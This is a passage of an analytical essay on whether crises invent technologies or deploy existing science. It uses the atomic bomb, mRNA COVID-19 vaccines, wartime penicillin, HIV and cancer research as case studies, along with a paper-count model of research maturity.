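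Benford, who heard the story from the physicist Edward Teller, claims that six more months of work would "without question" have solved the centrifuge's problems and given the Americans a bomb by the spring of 1944. This is much too confident. Beams had been working on separating isotopes since 1940, and no one succeeded with the centrifuge until the early 1950s. Benford is not neutral either, since his father-in-law worked on the theory of the centrifuge and is the hero of Benford's novel about it. Even if the uranium had been ready a year early, Los Alamos would still have had to design a bomb that could use it.

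Even so, the episode is a serious problem for any simple version of the existing-science view, because the invention took about another ten years although the principles were known, the money was available and the need was desperate. It is at least as serious a problem for the crisis-invention view, which implies that people in such a position would find the answer.

### How much sooner did the bomb come?

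Historians mostly discuss what might have delayed the bomb by months or a year or two. Wellerstein, for example, thinks the Americans would not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 without British pressure. The best evidence about longer delays comes from other countries.

Germany had the scientists who discovered fission, an early start and a war to win, but it never came close to making a bomb. Historians disagree about why. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, concluded that German scientists worked as hard as they could with the resources they had. Popp and colleagues reject this and argue that a German bomb programme "was never started". They think the greatest obstacle was that no German physicist had done what Frisch and Peierls did, so officials had no basis for a decision. Wellerstein thinks it mattered far more that Germany never reached the stage of industrial production.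 The last two explanations are compatible, because a government is unlikely to pay for enormous factories when nobody has shown that a bomb would work.

German physicists also measured the properties of graphite incorrectly, which left them dependent on scarce heavy water. Soviet scientists had published a correct result in an American journal in 1940, but the Germans apparently never noticed it. Popp and colleagues think Germany might just have managed to build a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had launched an aggressive programme by about mid-1940. War alone was therefore not enough to produce a bomb, even in a country with much of the necessary science.

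The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima had proved that such a weapon was possible. Spies had given its scientists thousands of pages of American and British secrets, without which, by common estimates, the test would have come one or two years later. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, did not test a bomb until 1952.

These dates suggest that the American bomb came at least five years before a determined rival could have built one alone. But Soviet and British leaders were responding to a weapon that already existed. Without the Second World War, no government would have had this proof that a bomb could work, and perhaps none would have felt the same urgency. *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project*, an essay on the decision to build the bomb, argues that even in wartime Washington would have rejected such an expensive project if it had not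 seemed useful against Germany.

Research would have continued in peacetime, though. All five major powers began work on reactors before they knew that reactors could make material for a bomb, partly because they hoped for a new source of energy. Reactors built for electricity would have produced plutonium as a by-product, and a bomb would gradually have become cheaper. A reasonable estimate is that the war brought the bomb forward by five to fifteen years, though the lower end is much better supported. The difference could have been even greater if no government had thought a bomb worth the effort in peacetime.

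Most of that gain came from the engineering. Major government commitment compressed the building of an industry into about three years, so k in the model T = D + E/k was very large. The effect on D is harder to judge. The search for basic facts lasted from the end of 1938 to about the middle of 1942, and Popp and colleagues think a well-funded, well-organised programme could have finished it much sooner. For most of that time the American effort was small and badly run. Lyman Briggs, the head of the uranium committee, filed away the British report that said a bomb was feasible, and his scientists did not see it until Mark Oliphant flew over from Birmingham to find out why nobody had replied.

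### How the three views fare

The uranium bomb is the best evidence for the existing-science view. Physicists had identified its material before the war, Frisch and Peierls worked out in days that it was feasible, and Groves was so sure of the design that he did not think it needed a full test. Nearly all the remaining work was construction and industrial chemistry on an unheard-of scale. Martin and Halina's claim is nearly true of this bomb, although Frisch and Peierls still had to make their estimate first.

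It is much less true of the plutonium bomb. Plutonium was discovered during the war, its behaviour as a metal was unknown, and a single measurement in 1944 ruled out the planned design. But researchers could nearly always say in advance what they needed to find out, such as whether element 94 would split, how many neutrons would come out, and how much plutonium-240 there would be. The directed-research view describes this work better than either of its rivals. The trouble at Hanford in September 1944 is a partial exception, because the engineers ran into the effect before they had thought to ask about it, though by then they had a reactor whose behaviour showed that something was wrong.

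Fermi's team began splitting uranium in 1934 without knowing it, and mistook the fragments for new heavy elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that same year that the nucleus might be breaking up, but she offered no proof and few people paid attention. For four years, some of the best physicists in the world had evidence of fission but didn't recognize it because they were trying to answer a different question. A government that wanted an atomic bomb in 1935 could have paid for faster work and still got the same mistaken interpretation.

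## The mRNA vaccines: decades of research and eleven months of development

A government that wanted an mRNA vaccine in 1995 would have had a similar problem. Researchers could already make mRNA in a test tube and had used it to provoke an immune response in mice. But they did not yet understand how badly the immune system would react to the mRNA itself, so few were looking for a way to prevent the reaction. By January 2020 researchers had solved that problem and several others, and eleven months later people were getting the vaccines.

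### How the vaccine works

A cell keeps its genes as DNA in its nucleus. To make a protein, it copies the gene into a short-lived molecule called messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries the instructions out of the nucleus to the machinery that builds proteins. An mRNA vaccine contains instructions for one protein from a virus, and the vaccinated person's cells produce that protein for a while. The immune system learns to recognise the protein and can respond quickly if the virus arrives.

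The mRNA COVID-19 vaccines carry instructions for making the spike, the protein that the virus uses to get into cells. The mRNA travels inside a tiny particle of fat and never enters the cell's nucleus, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

Many older vaccines contain a weakened or killed virus, which manufacturers have to grow in cells over months. To target a new virus with an mRNA vaccine, a manufacturer changes the mRNA sequence and little else. In *Protecting Human Health through Biotechnology Breakthroughs and Platforms*, Afeyan (2021) says that making the mRNA takes a single biochemical step. Afeyan co-founded and chairs the vaccine company Moderna, so he has a stake in the subject, but nobody disputes this point. The technology had this advantage before the pandemic, so the crisis did not create it.

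### Where the parts came from

Biologists identified mRNA in the early 1960s. In 1984 Paul Krieg and Douglas Melton showed that an enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria could make large quantities of mRNA in a test tube. The Nobel Prize's *Discoveries concerning nucleoside base modifications* (2023) traces this method to decades of basic research on how cells copy their genes.

Getting mRNA into cells was harder. In 1978 researchers managed it by trapping the molecule in small bubbles of fat. Philip Felgner later made fats with a positive electric charge, which bind negatively charged mRNA, but they had unwanted side effects in living animals. Pieter Cullis's team at the University of British Columbia addressed this problem with fats that are positively charged in acid, when the manufacturer mixes them with the mRNA, but lose their charge in the body, which makes them less toxic. Companies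 then screened large numbers of these fats to find better ones.

The immune reaction was the least obvious problem. In the late 1990s the biochemist Katalin Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman, who wanted to make an HIV vaccine, began working together at the University of Pennsylvania. They gave mRNA to dendritic cells, which alert the rest of the immune system to an infection. The mRNA activated the cells, which were reacting to it much as they would to an invading virus. Karikó and Weissman at first took the activation for a good sign, since active dendritic cells are better at starting an immune response. Like Fermi's team in 1934, they observed the important result some years before they understood it.

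They then noticed that mRNA from animal cells did not provoke the reaction, while RNA from bacteria or made in a test tube did. Animal RNA contains many chemically altered nucleosides, the building blocks of RNA. In 2005 Karikó and Weissman reported that replacing one nucleoside, uridine, with an altered version such as pseudouridine stopped the dendritic cells from reacting. Biochemists had known of pseudouridine since 1951, but not that it could keep mRNA from provoking an immune reaction. In 2008 researchers found that pseudouridine also made mRNA more stable and led cells to make more protein from it.

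The spike design came out of research on a failed 1966 vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in babies. That research eventually showed that the virus's surface protein changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell, and that the earlier shape is a better target. Researchers identified this shape in RSV in 2013 and in a human coronavirus in 2016.

In 2017, less than three years before the pandemic began, researchers working on MERS, a coronavirus disease first identified in 2012, found a way to lock the virus's spike protein in the shape it has before it fuses with a cell. They did this by replacing two of the spike's amino acids with proline, a stiffer one. *Antibodies and vaccines against Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus*, a 2019 review, reports that the locked spike provoked stronger and broader antibody responses than the natural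 one. Most approved COVID-19 vaccines use the same two changes, according to *Proscan*.

### From genome to authorisation

The table gives the timeline of the Moderna vaccine, whose dates are the best documented. The dates come from Afeyan, GAO and *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*.

| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese authorities share the virus's genome |
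| 13 January | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settle the vaccine's sequence |
| About 24 February | Moderna delivers doses for the first human trial |
| 16 March | The first volunteer gets a dose |
| 15 May | The US government announces Operation Warp Speed |
| July | The final trial begins, with 30,000 volunteers |
| 15 November | Moderna learns that the vaccine works |
| 18 December | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises it for emergency use |

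The FDA had authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech a few days earlier, and Americans began getting it on 14 December. Gross and Sampat compare the release of the genome with the Tizard mission, which gave American engineers the magnetron in 1940. But unlike Tizard, who shared his secrets with two allies, China published the genome for everyone.

The two days of design are the best-known part of this timeline, but they matter least for judging the effect of the crisis. Moderna took 340 days to get from a sequence to an authorised vaccine. The first volunteer received a dose after 63 days, so about four-fifths of the time went on testing the vaccine in people and reviewing the results.

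Few experts expected a vaccine so quickly. According to ISGlobal, the previous record was four years, for the mumps vaccine in the 1960s. In March 2020, *Progress and Prospects on Vaccine Development against SARS-CoV-2* warned that mRNA vaccines might need extra time, because none had reached the market and nobody had established quality standards for them. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* recalls that in February Anthony Fauci, a senior official at NIH, forecast a vaccine in 12 to 18 months. Many people thought this far too optimistic, but the vaccines arrived even sooner.

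### What people did faster

Vaccine developers normally take the steps one after another, partly because each trial costs more than the one before, and a company wants to know that a small trial has succeeded before it pays for a large one. GAO found that the six companies in the American programme mostly kept to the usual steps but overlapped them. At least half began human trials before they had finished some of the animal studies, relying instead on results from earlier vaccines of the same type. Every company that started a final-stage trial by January 2021 did so before its first-stage trial had ended.

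They also cut the pauses between trials. One company told GAO that it would normally spend about six months reviewing the results of a second-stage trial before starting the next, but took three weeks in 2020. Another skipped the search for the lowest effective dose. It chose a dose that people could tolerate and that seemed likely to protect them, and accepted that it might be using more vaccine than necessary.

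The main compromise was a shorter observation period. The FDA authorised the two mRNA vaccines after volunteers had been followed for a median of about two months, whereas an ordinary licence usually needs at least six months. The FDA reasoned that most harmful effects appear within about six weeks of vaccination.

The virus itself shortened the trials in a way that money could not. In such a trial, some volunteers get the vaccine and others a placebo, and the researchers wait for people to fall ill. If a share p of the placebo group and a share v of the vaccinated group catch the disease, the vaccine's efficacy is

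1 − v/p.

A vaccine trial finishes sooner when the disease is common. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a trial has 15,000 people in each group and needs 150 cases in the placebo group. If 1% of unvaccinated people fall ill every three months, that takes three months. If the disease is ten times rarer, it takes two and a half years. Early in 2020 some people worried that the virus might come under control before anyone could test a vaccine, but there were enough infections for the trials. The FDA wanted an efficacy of at least 50%, according to *What you need to know about Covid-19 vaccine trials* (2022), and both mRNA vaccines reached about 95%.

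Companies also built factories and made doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked, much as the Army built Oak Ridge before it had a working barrier. Production was still slower than testing. Moncef Slaoui, who led the American programme, had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury judges roughly ten times too high. By the end of January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses. Some suppliers took 4 to 12 weeks to deliver items that had taken one week before the pandemic.

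### Operation Warp Speed and its money

In February 2020 Peter Navarro, an adviser to President Trump, called for a "Manhattan Project" for vaccines with "multiple shots on goal". Operation Warp Speed, a joint programme of the US health and defence departments, took up this approach. It backed six vaccines of three types: two used mRNA, two used a harmless virus to carry a gene into cells, and two contained the spike protein itself. The programme paid for trials and factories and promised to buy doses, so the companies would lose less if their vaccines failed, but it did no research of its own.

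Warp Speed's decision to back six vaccines made sense given how often vaccines fail. *Could we have had mRNA vaccines earlier?*, an essay by Tim Hwang for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that only 6 to 11% of vaccines get through clinical trials. If six candidates each had an independent 11% chance, the chance of at least one success would be about 50%. At 6% it would be about 31%. By the spring of 2021 the FDA had authorised three of the six. Warp Speed had chosen vaccines with good early results, so its odds were presumably better than average.

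But the six were less independent than they looked. All of them trained the immune system to recognise the spike, so they would probably all have failed if it had been a poor target. Earlier research on coronaviruses had shown that the spike was likely to be a good one.

Money did not guarantee success either. Sanofi and GSK, two large and experienced companies, were awarded $2.1 billion, second only to Moderna's $2.48 billion, but their joint vaccine had not entered its final trial by January 2021. Pfizer's $1.95 billion was only for doses, so Warp Speed did not pay to develop the first vaccine the FDA authorised. Pfizer's partner, BioNTech, did get $445 million from the German government to speed up its work.

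Most of the American money went through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a small agency that Congress created in 2006 to prepare medicines for emergencies. According to Gross and Sampat, BARDA's COVID-19 contracts totalled $26.5 billion by the spring of 2021, compared with about $4 billion in COVID-19 grants from NIH. About three-quarters of BARDA's total was for vaccines. This agrees with GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), which found that the government had committed at least $20 billion to the vaccine programme by mid-March.

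These figures cover all types of vaccine. In *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023) counted only US government spending on the mRNA vaccines. They listed the researchers behind the key patents, traced the NIH grants that supported the relevant work, and added contracts from BARDA and the Department of Defense. The table gives their totals in 2022 dollars.

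| Purpose | 1985 to 2019 | January 2020 to March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Research, development and trials | $337 million | about $2.3 billion |
| Manufacturing capacity | included above | $58 million |
| Buying doses | none | $29.2 billion |

During the pandemic, the government spent over 90 times as much on these vaccines as it had in the previous 35 years. Only about $50 million of the new money, less than 0.2%, went to basic research and turning it into treatments. This is good evidence for the existing-science view, since the people in charge evidently did not think they needed a new discovery. It is not conclusive, because Los Alamos also cost little compared with the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford, yet its measurements changed the design of the bomb.

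The $337 million understates what the earlier work cost. Lalani and colleagues left out $5.9 billion in indirectly related NIH grants, as well as all spending by companies and other governments. Canada paid for much of Cullis's research, for example, and Germany supported BioNTech's founders from the late 1990s.

Nearly two-thirds of the $337 million came from agencies that were preparing for emergencies. In 2016, BARDA gave Moderna $148 million for a Zika vaccine, and the Department of Defense spent $72 million, partly to protect soldiers from infectious diseases. Earlier, smaller threats therefore helped produce the science that was ready in 2020. This gives some support to the view that crises invent technologies, although the modified nucleoside and the fats came from researchers who were not responding to an emergency.

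### Was the science ready, or only neglected?

By early 2020 Moderna had spent more than $2 billion, and still no regulator had approved an mRNA medicine. This is a difficulty for the existing-science view. If researchers had solved the main problem in 2005, it is unclear why there was no product fifteen years later.

Hwang argues, in the essay also titled *Progress Deferred*, that the field lacked money and attention, not knowledge. He gives three reasons. Earlier vaccines based on DNA had disappointed people, and mRNA had a reputation as a fragile molecule that would be hard to manufacture. Drug companies disliked vaccines because demand was unpredictable and profits were low. And Karikó and Weissman were much better at research than at promoting it or running a business.

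NIH turned down Karikó and Weissman's funding proposals, and leading journals rejected their 2005 paper, one calling it only an "incremental improvement". They were invited to speak about it twice in the next few years. According to Progress Educational Trust, Weissman told the BBC that people at meetings would say mRNA would "never work". The pair's company closed in 2009, and their university licensed the patents to a small laboratory supplier for $300,000. At Harvard, Luigi Warren nearly gave up a project in 2007–08 because cells kept rejecting his mRNA, before somebody mentioned the 2005 paper to him. His research later led to the founding of Moderna.

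Hwang goes too far in concluding that "no fundamental impediments" stood in the way except resources. He bases this on how quickly the remaining problems were solved once governments paid, but that speed is evidence about what researchers knew in 2020, not in 2005. The locked coronavirus spike dates from 2017, and Hwang himself says that Moderna significantly improved the fat particles after it turned to vaccines in 2013. If COVID-19 had appeared in 2010, a programme as large as Warp Speed would have had the modified nucleoside but not the best form of the spike. However, more money in the 2000s might have produced those later advances sooner.

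The neglect was also less severe in the 2010s. Moderna raised $240 million from the drug company AstraZeneca in 2013, and by 2020 it had spent about six times what the US government had provided in direct support for mRNA vaccines over 35 years. A more modest version of Hwang's claim seems right, which is that with better funding after 2005, somebody could probably have had an mRNA vaccine against some disease on the market by the mid-2010s.

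At a rough guess, the pandemic probably brought the first mRNA vaccine of any kind forward by about three to five years. Companies began testing mRNA vaccines against infectious diseases in people in 2013, with one for rabies, and by Hwang's figures an average vaccine takes nearly eleven years to develop. That suggests the first would otherwise have arrived in the mid-2020s. The delay without the pandemic could have been longer, because BioNTech was short of cash in 2019 and raised little more than half of what it had originally hoped for when it sold shares that October.

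Researchers had the locked spike for MERS before they had it for the Covid virus. There is still no approved MERS vaccine, according to *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine elicits robust and protective neutralizing antibody responses*, which mentions cases from 2025. The disease has killed more than a third of the people known to have caught it, but there have been only about 2,600 confirmed cases since 2012. A company would have few customers for a vaccine and could hardly run an ordinary efficacy trial with so few infections. The Covid pandemic supplied the buyers and the infections, which more laboratory research could not have done.

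The large trials also produced knowledge, because nobody knew beforehand whether an mRNA vaccine would protect people from COVID-19, or how well. In the summer of 2020 many people thought the vaccine from Oxford University and AstraZeneca was the most promising candidate, because it used a harmless virus, an approach researchers had already tried against other diseases. The trials had a clear question and a standard way to answer it, so the directed-research view fits this part of the story well. But a government could not have got the same answer by paying for trials in 1995, when the mRNA would still have provoked the reaction that Karikó and Weissman later learned to avoid.

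### mRNA vaccines for other diseases

The pandemic showed that mRNA vaccines can work in people and that companies can make them in very large quantities. Progress since then has varied by disease. By February 2025 an mRNA vaccine against RSV was in use, according to *Considerations for mRNA Product Development, Regulation and Deployment Across the Lifecycle* (2025). Two months later, Timmerman Report's *We Need an mRNA Champion in a Red Cape* (2025) described vaccines against herpes simplex as still under investigation. In January 2026 personalised cancer vaccines were in late-stage development, according to The Medicine Maker's *How Speed, Scale and Science Can Personalize the Pandemic Response*.

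RSV was probably the easiest of these, because researchers had known since 2013 which shape of its protein to target. Although changing a vaccine's sequence takes days, researchers working on herpes and cancer still have to find out which proteins to put in the vaccine and whether the immune response will be strong enough to help.

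## Whether readiness can be judged before the outcome is known

The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 arrived within a year, while researchers are still working on those against herpes. The science may well have been mature for COVID-19 but not for herpes. But if the only evidence for this is that one vaccine arrived and the other did not, the explanation is circular, and no outcome could count against the view that crises only deploy existing science.

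People can easily reason this way without noticing. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* compares companies that developed an mRNA vaccine quickly with others that did not, although some of them worked under the same national regulations. It attributes the result to an "overwhelming difference in technological readiness". The comparison includes companies that failed, which most accounts of the vaccines leave out, but the author assessed the companies' readiness only after the outcome was known.

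A fair test must include failed programmes. Suppose ten crash programmes succeeded and all ten rested on mature science. If ninety others failed and their science was mature too, maturity is of little use for predicting which programmes will work. The test also needs a measure of maturity that is set in advance, or at least does not depend on the result. Historians cannot set one in advance, but they can ask what researchers knew when an effort began. Even then, the test will always leave out programmes that nobody started because experts had dismissed them as hopeless.

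### Penicillin by two routes

Wartime penicillin is an unusually good case for such a test because the efforts to grow more of the mould and to synthesise the drug had the same goal, took place during the same war and involved many of the same companies.

Howard Florey and Norman Heatley, two of the Oxford scientists who had first treated infected mice with penicillin, flew to the United States in July 1941 to ask for help producing it. Their team grew the mould on the surface of a liquid. By early 1941 this had produced enough penicillin to try on six patients, at doses that turned out to be too low. A deep tank would hold much more mould, but the mould needs air, so engineers had to stir the tank and blow air through it without damaging the cells or letting in other microbes.

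Chemists had been working on that problem since the First World War, though not for medicine. Bud (2011), in *Innovators, deep fermentation and antibiotics*, traces the method to the makers of citric acid, which flavours and preserves food, and gluconic acid, an industrial cleaner. Pfizer tried deep tanks for citric acid after 1917, could not get them to work properly and used shallow trays instead. From 1929 it made gluconic acid with submerged mould, in stirred and aerated flasks of about a litre. But a German paper of the time reported that submerged mould converted only 19% of the sugar in 40 days, compared with 90% for mould in a shallow layer. During the 1930s chemists in Prague, Delft and the US Department of Agriculture read one another's papers and improved the technique.

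Historians disagree about how advanced deep fermentation was before the war. Swann (1983), in *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*, says Pfizer made citric acid this way from 1923, but Bud says the company was using trays then. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* also describes moulds growing in large vats before penicillin reached America. In all of these accounts, people had grown related moulds submerged in liquid, and sold the product, well before the war.

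Florey's American contacts sent him to a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. Andrew Moyer, a researcher there, had about ten years' experience of deep fermentation and of this family of moulds, and he soon showed how to get much more penicillin. The laboratory's researchers also looked for better strains of mould and found one in a Peoria market. Pfizer built a 7,000-gallon fermenter in the autumn of 1943. According to *Antibacterial Warfare* (Short, 2021), the United States had enough penicillin for only about 100 patients at the end of 1942, but the Allies had adequate stocks by 1944.

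In 1941 this outcome was far from obvious. Yields were low and costs were rising. Newton Richards, the head of OSRD's medical branch, started the search for a synthetic drug largely because he doubted that fermentation would ever produce enough. Short's figures imply that a gram of pure penicillin cost at least $2,000 at first and still cost about $100 in April 1944. Biochemists in both countries thought they could synthesise the drug in a reasonable time.

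However, they did not know what the molecule was. Until 1943 they did not even know that it contained sulphur. Swann notes that the Oxford chemists reported a positive test for sulphur in a paper that year but left the element out of their formulae, perhaps because earlier publications had ruled it out. The British and American samples also differed, because the moulds made two different forms of penicillin. In late 1943 Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain at Oxford proposed a structure with an unusual ring of four atoms, but chemists at the American company Merck could not confirm it. At about the same time, the US government was setting up its main synthesis contracts with a group of drug companies and two universities.

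Crystallographers at Oxford confirmed the ring in January 1945 by studying how penicillin crystals scattered X-rays. The synthesis was still largely trial and error. Time magazine described how the biochemist Vincent du Vigneaud and his colleagues repeatedly tried to combine two of the pieces that natural penicillin breaks down into. Some of the products killed germs weakly, but so do many unrelated chemicals, so the team had to run a long series of tests to find out whether any of them contained penicillin. The government withdrew its support in December 1945. John Sheehan, a chemist at MIT, completed the first full synthesis in 1957.

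Even with only the records of late 1943, one can identify the right route by asking which rested on mature science. Engineers could describe the tanks they needed and had already run smaller ones with similar moulds, while chemists still disagreed about the structure of the molecule they were supposed to make. Bush, Richards and many biochemists had most of this information and still expected too much from synthesis. Applying the existing-science view to the same records gives a better prediction than these experts made, so the view is not only hindsight.

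The two routes are not perfectly comparable. The main synthesis contracts came more than two years after Florey's visit, and the success of the fermented drug made the synthetic one much less urgent. Gross and Sampat say it made the whole synthesis effort moot. If fermentation had failed, the government would surely have kept paying the chemists, and they might have finished well before 1957. They probably would not have finished before the war ended, though, because they did not agree on the drug's structure until its last few months.

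Wartime researchers in the failed programme did work out the structure of penicillin. That was a well-defined question, and their success is much what the directed-research view predicts. But synthesising the molecule was an equally well-defined problem, and it took another twelve years. Being able to state what is missing evidently helps researchers, but they cannot judge from that alone how hard it will be to find.

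Mature science was not enough by itself either. Konrad Bernhauer in Prague, an active Nazi and probably the leading expert on this kind of fermentation before the war, learned of the Oxford work and developed his own deep fermentation process for penicillin. German officials gave it little priority until the very end of the war, partly because German companies were strong in synthetic drugs. When the Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944, the Hoechst works could make only enough penicillin to dust on superficial wounds.

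### HIV and cancer

Some urgent goals, most clearly an HIV vaccine, have had plenty of money for decades. In *NIH funding for vaccine readiness before the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), Kiszewski, Cleary and colleagues matched published papers to the NIH grants that supported them. They linked about $9.2 billion of NIH money to HIV vaccine research between 2000 and 2019, twelve times as much as to coronavirus vaccines. No HIV vaccine had been approved when they wrote. Ebola and dengue both had approved vaccines, though NIH had funded little of the published research on those vaccines.

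HIV mutates very quickly, and almost nobody clears the infection without help, so researchers had no natural recovery to imitate. Most people who caught COVID-19 recovered, which at least showed that the immune system could defeat the virus. Researchers could have pointed out this difference in January 2020, before any trial showed which vaccine worked.

The American cancer effort is a less exact comparison, because cancer was neither new nor unexpected when Congress passed the National Cancer Act in 1971. Funding then rose steeply. McNamee and Ledley (2017) found in *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer* that the number of new cancer drugs approved each year hardly changed between 1950 and the late 1980s, although scientists published more than 700,000 papers on cancer in those years. Approvals began to rise about 16 years after funding did.

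The planners of the 1970s put much of the money into basic research because they believed it would uncover the causes of cancer, so they did not assume that the science was ready. Scientists later found many of the genes and proteins that drive tumours, and later drugs act on them. The money probably sped up those discoveries, but they still took longer than most emergencies last. The record is therefore discouraging for anyone who wants a cure by a deadline, though it does not show that governments cannot buy discoveries.

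### Counting papers to measure maturity

In all these cases somebody has to decide what counts as the missing knowledge. Researchers at Bentley University have tried to avoid this judgment with the Technology Innovation Maturation Evaluation (TIME) model, which calculates maturity from the number of papers on a subject.

The first step is to choose a technology. For a new drug this is usually its target, the molecule in the body that the drug acts on. The researchers then search PubMed, a large index of biomedical papers, and add up the papers on that target year by year. Next they fit a curve to the running total:

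log N = log L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here N is the number of papers published by year t, L is the total the literature will eventually approach, r sets how fast it grows, and t₀ is the midpoint. On a logarithmic scale, the curve looks like a stretched S that starts almost flat, climbs steeply while the literature grows roughly exponentially, and flattens again.

The last step is to find the two bends. The initiation point is where growth speeds up most sharply, and the established point is where it slows down most sharply. For this curve they always lie at

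t₀ − 1.32/r and t₀ + 1.32/r.

Suppose, for example, that a subject will eventually have 10,000 papers and r is 0.105 a year. It reaches its initiation point at about 7 papers, its midpoint at 100 and, some 25 years after initiation, its established point at about 1,430. More than four-fifths of the papers are still to come then, and the researchers do not regard the subject as finished. They suggest that papers multiply as long as each answer raises new questions, and that slower growth is a sign of fewer surprises.

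McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, applied the model to 138 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014. They could not identify a target for 17 of the drugs, and the papers on the targets of another 19 did not fit the curve, which left 102. The median initiation point was 1974. From there it took a median of 25 years to reach the established point, about 29 to begin trials in people and 36 to win approval. The FDA approved none of the 102 before the established point. Companies had started trials of 29 drugs before that point, and those drugs spent an average of 11.5 years in trials, compared with 8.5 for the rest.

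These results are weaker support for the existing-science view than they seem. McNamee and colleagues studied only successful drugs, and they say they do not know how many drugs failed because research on the target was immature. Most drugs that enter trials fail, and many of those failures must have had well-studied targets. The order of events is also less surprising than it sounds, because something that typically takes 25 years will usually happen before something that takes 36.

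The difference in trial times partly follows from the first result. A drug that enters trials six years before the established point and wins approval only after it must spend at least six years in trials. Some of the extra three years may therefore come from how the researchers sorted the drugs, and only the rest would be evidence that immature science slows trials.

McNamee and Ledley found a more serious exception in their study of cancer drugs. Researchers had discovered 65 of these drugs by screening, which means testing many compounds on cells or animals to see what works, without needing to know the target. Of those, 44 (68%) won approval before the established point, compared with only 10 (14%) of the 73 drugs designed around a known target or made from biological molecules such as antibodies. Among the drugs approved from 2010 to 2014, those found by screening also spent longer in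 trials if they entered early, but there were only 15 of them and the difference could easily be chance.

This exception makes sense because somebody designing a drug to block a protein has to understand the protein, while somebody screening compounds, as in the wartime search for malaria drugs, only has to recognise a good result. Penicillin belongs with the screened drugs, since Alexander Fleming saw the mould killing bacteria long before anyone knew how it did so. A technology can therefore be ready for one method of research but not for another, so no single date of maturity covers both.

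Some of the Bentley group's evidence does include failures. McNamee and Ledley report that investors had put more than $5 billion into gene therapy companies by 2012, mostly for technologies that had not reached the midpoint of their curves, and that none of these investments had led to a product. This is close to the evidence a fair test requires, but it covers only one field, and the companies could have failed for other reasons.

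McNamee and Ledley also concede that the growth in papers might slow because a drug is close to approval, rather than the drug succeeding because the research has matured. They add that the model cannot predict when growth will slow and can only identify the established point afterward. A government could therefore use it to judge whether a field is mature now, but not when it will be.

The model could be badly wrong in wartime. American physicists largely stopped publishing on fission in 1940 because they feared helping Germany. A curve fitted to their papers would have flattened that year and made fission look established, although nobody had yet run a chain reaction.

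### Where the model placed mRNA

Kiszewski and colleagues, who also work at Bentley, applied the model to COVID-19 vaccines. They searched PubMed in June 2020, about five months before anyone knew whether an mRNA vaccine worked, so at least the data did not depend on the outcome. The table gives their results for the seven technologies that had emerged since 1980.

| Vaccine technology | Papers up to 2019 | Past the established point? |
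|---|---|---|
| Proteins made by genetic engineering | 21,742 | Yes, before 2010 |
| DNA | 7,621 | Yes, before 2010 |
| TLR9 agonists (an additive that stimulates immunity) | 1,227 | Yes, before 2010 |
| Harmless viruses that carry a gene | 1,191 | Yes, before 2010 |
| Virus-like particles | 801 | No |
| mRNA | 767 | No |
| Nanoparticles | 761 | No |

A cautious government going by this table would have preferred DNA to mRNA. Operation Warp Speed backed no DNA vaccine, and the first two vaccines the FDA authorised used mRNA. The nanoparticle result is harder to interpret, because Kiszewski and colleagues mainly counted particles that carry proteins, not the fat particles that carry mRNA.

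Kiszewski and colleagues submitted their paper in December 2020, after the first trial results. In their results they still place mRNA short of the established point, adding that growth had begun to slow but that they could not calculate a date with confidence. Their discussion is more favourable and describes mRNA research as "just now achieving" the maturity associated with success. By April 2021, Henrichs's press release for the university, *COVID-19 vaccines built on $17 billion in NIH funding*, described mRNA as having "only recently reached an established point". In the same release Fred Ledley, a co-author of the paper, credited the speed of the vaccines to "a tool kit of established technologies".

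All three descriptions rest on the same data, but each makes mRNA sound more mature than the one before. This is a small example of the circularity problem, and it affected people who had built a model partly to avoid it.

Kiszewski and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend on moving the established point. For a vaccine, cells have to make only a little protein for a short time, and people need only a few doses. To treat a disease caused by a missing protein, cells might have to make much more of it for years. So the same technology could be good enough for a vaccine but too weak to treat such a disease. This explanation is plausible, and somebody could have proposed it before the trials. Kiszewski and colleagues also point out that nobody had applied the model to vaccines before.

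A likelier reason for the miss is that paper counts measure attention as well as knowledge. Karikó and Weissman solved mRNA's main problem in 2005, but very few people noticed for years. A neglected field has a small, late-growing literature even if someone has already made its most important discovery. The search for papers on mRNA vaccines would also have missed much of the work on fat particles and on the coronavirus spike. The DNA total, by contrast, was too high because it included many papers that were really about mRNA.

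The mRNA result therefore counts more against the measure than against the existing-science view. But if people who hold that view use the model to count the 102 drugs as evidence that success needs mature science, they must also count the mRNA vaccines as evidence that success is sometimes possible without it.

### What experts expected

Another way to judge readiness in advance is to ask experts, but their record is mixed. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the science of the day. Physicists were putting far more energy into their experiments than they got out, and nobody knew of a nucleus that could sustain a chain reaction. Szilard thought of a chain reaction soon after he read a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech. Rutherford's forecast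 was proved wrong nine years after he made it, when Fermi's reactor ran in Chicago.

Rutherford wrongly assumed that what nobody could do in 1933 would stay out of reach. An expert can know exactly what is missing and still not know when somebody will find it. Researchers discovered fission five years later, in an experiment unrelated to producing power.

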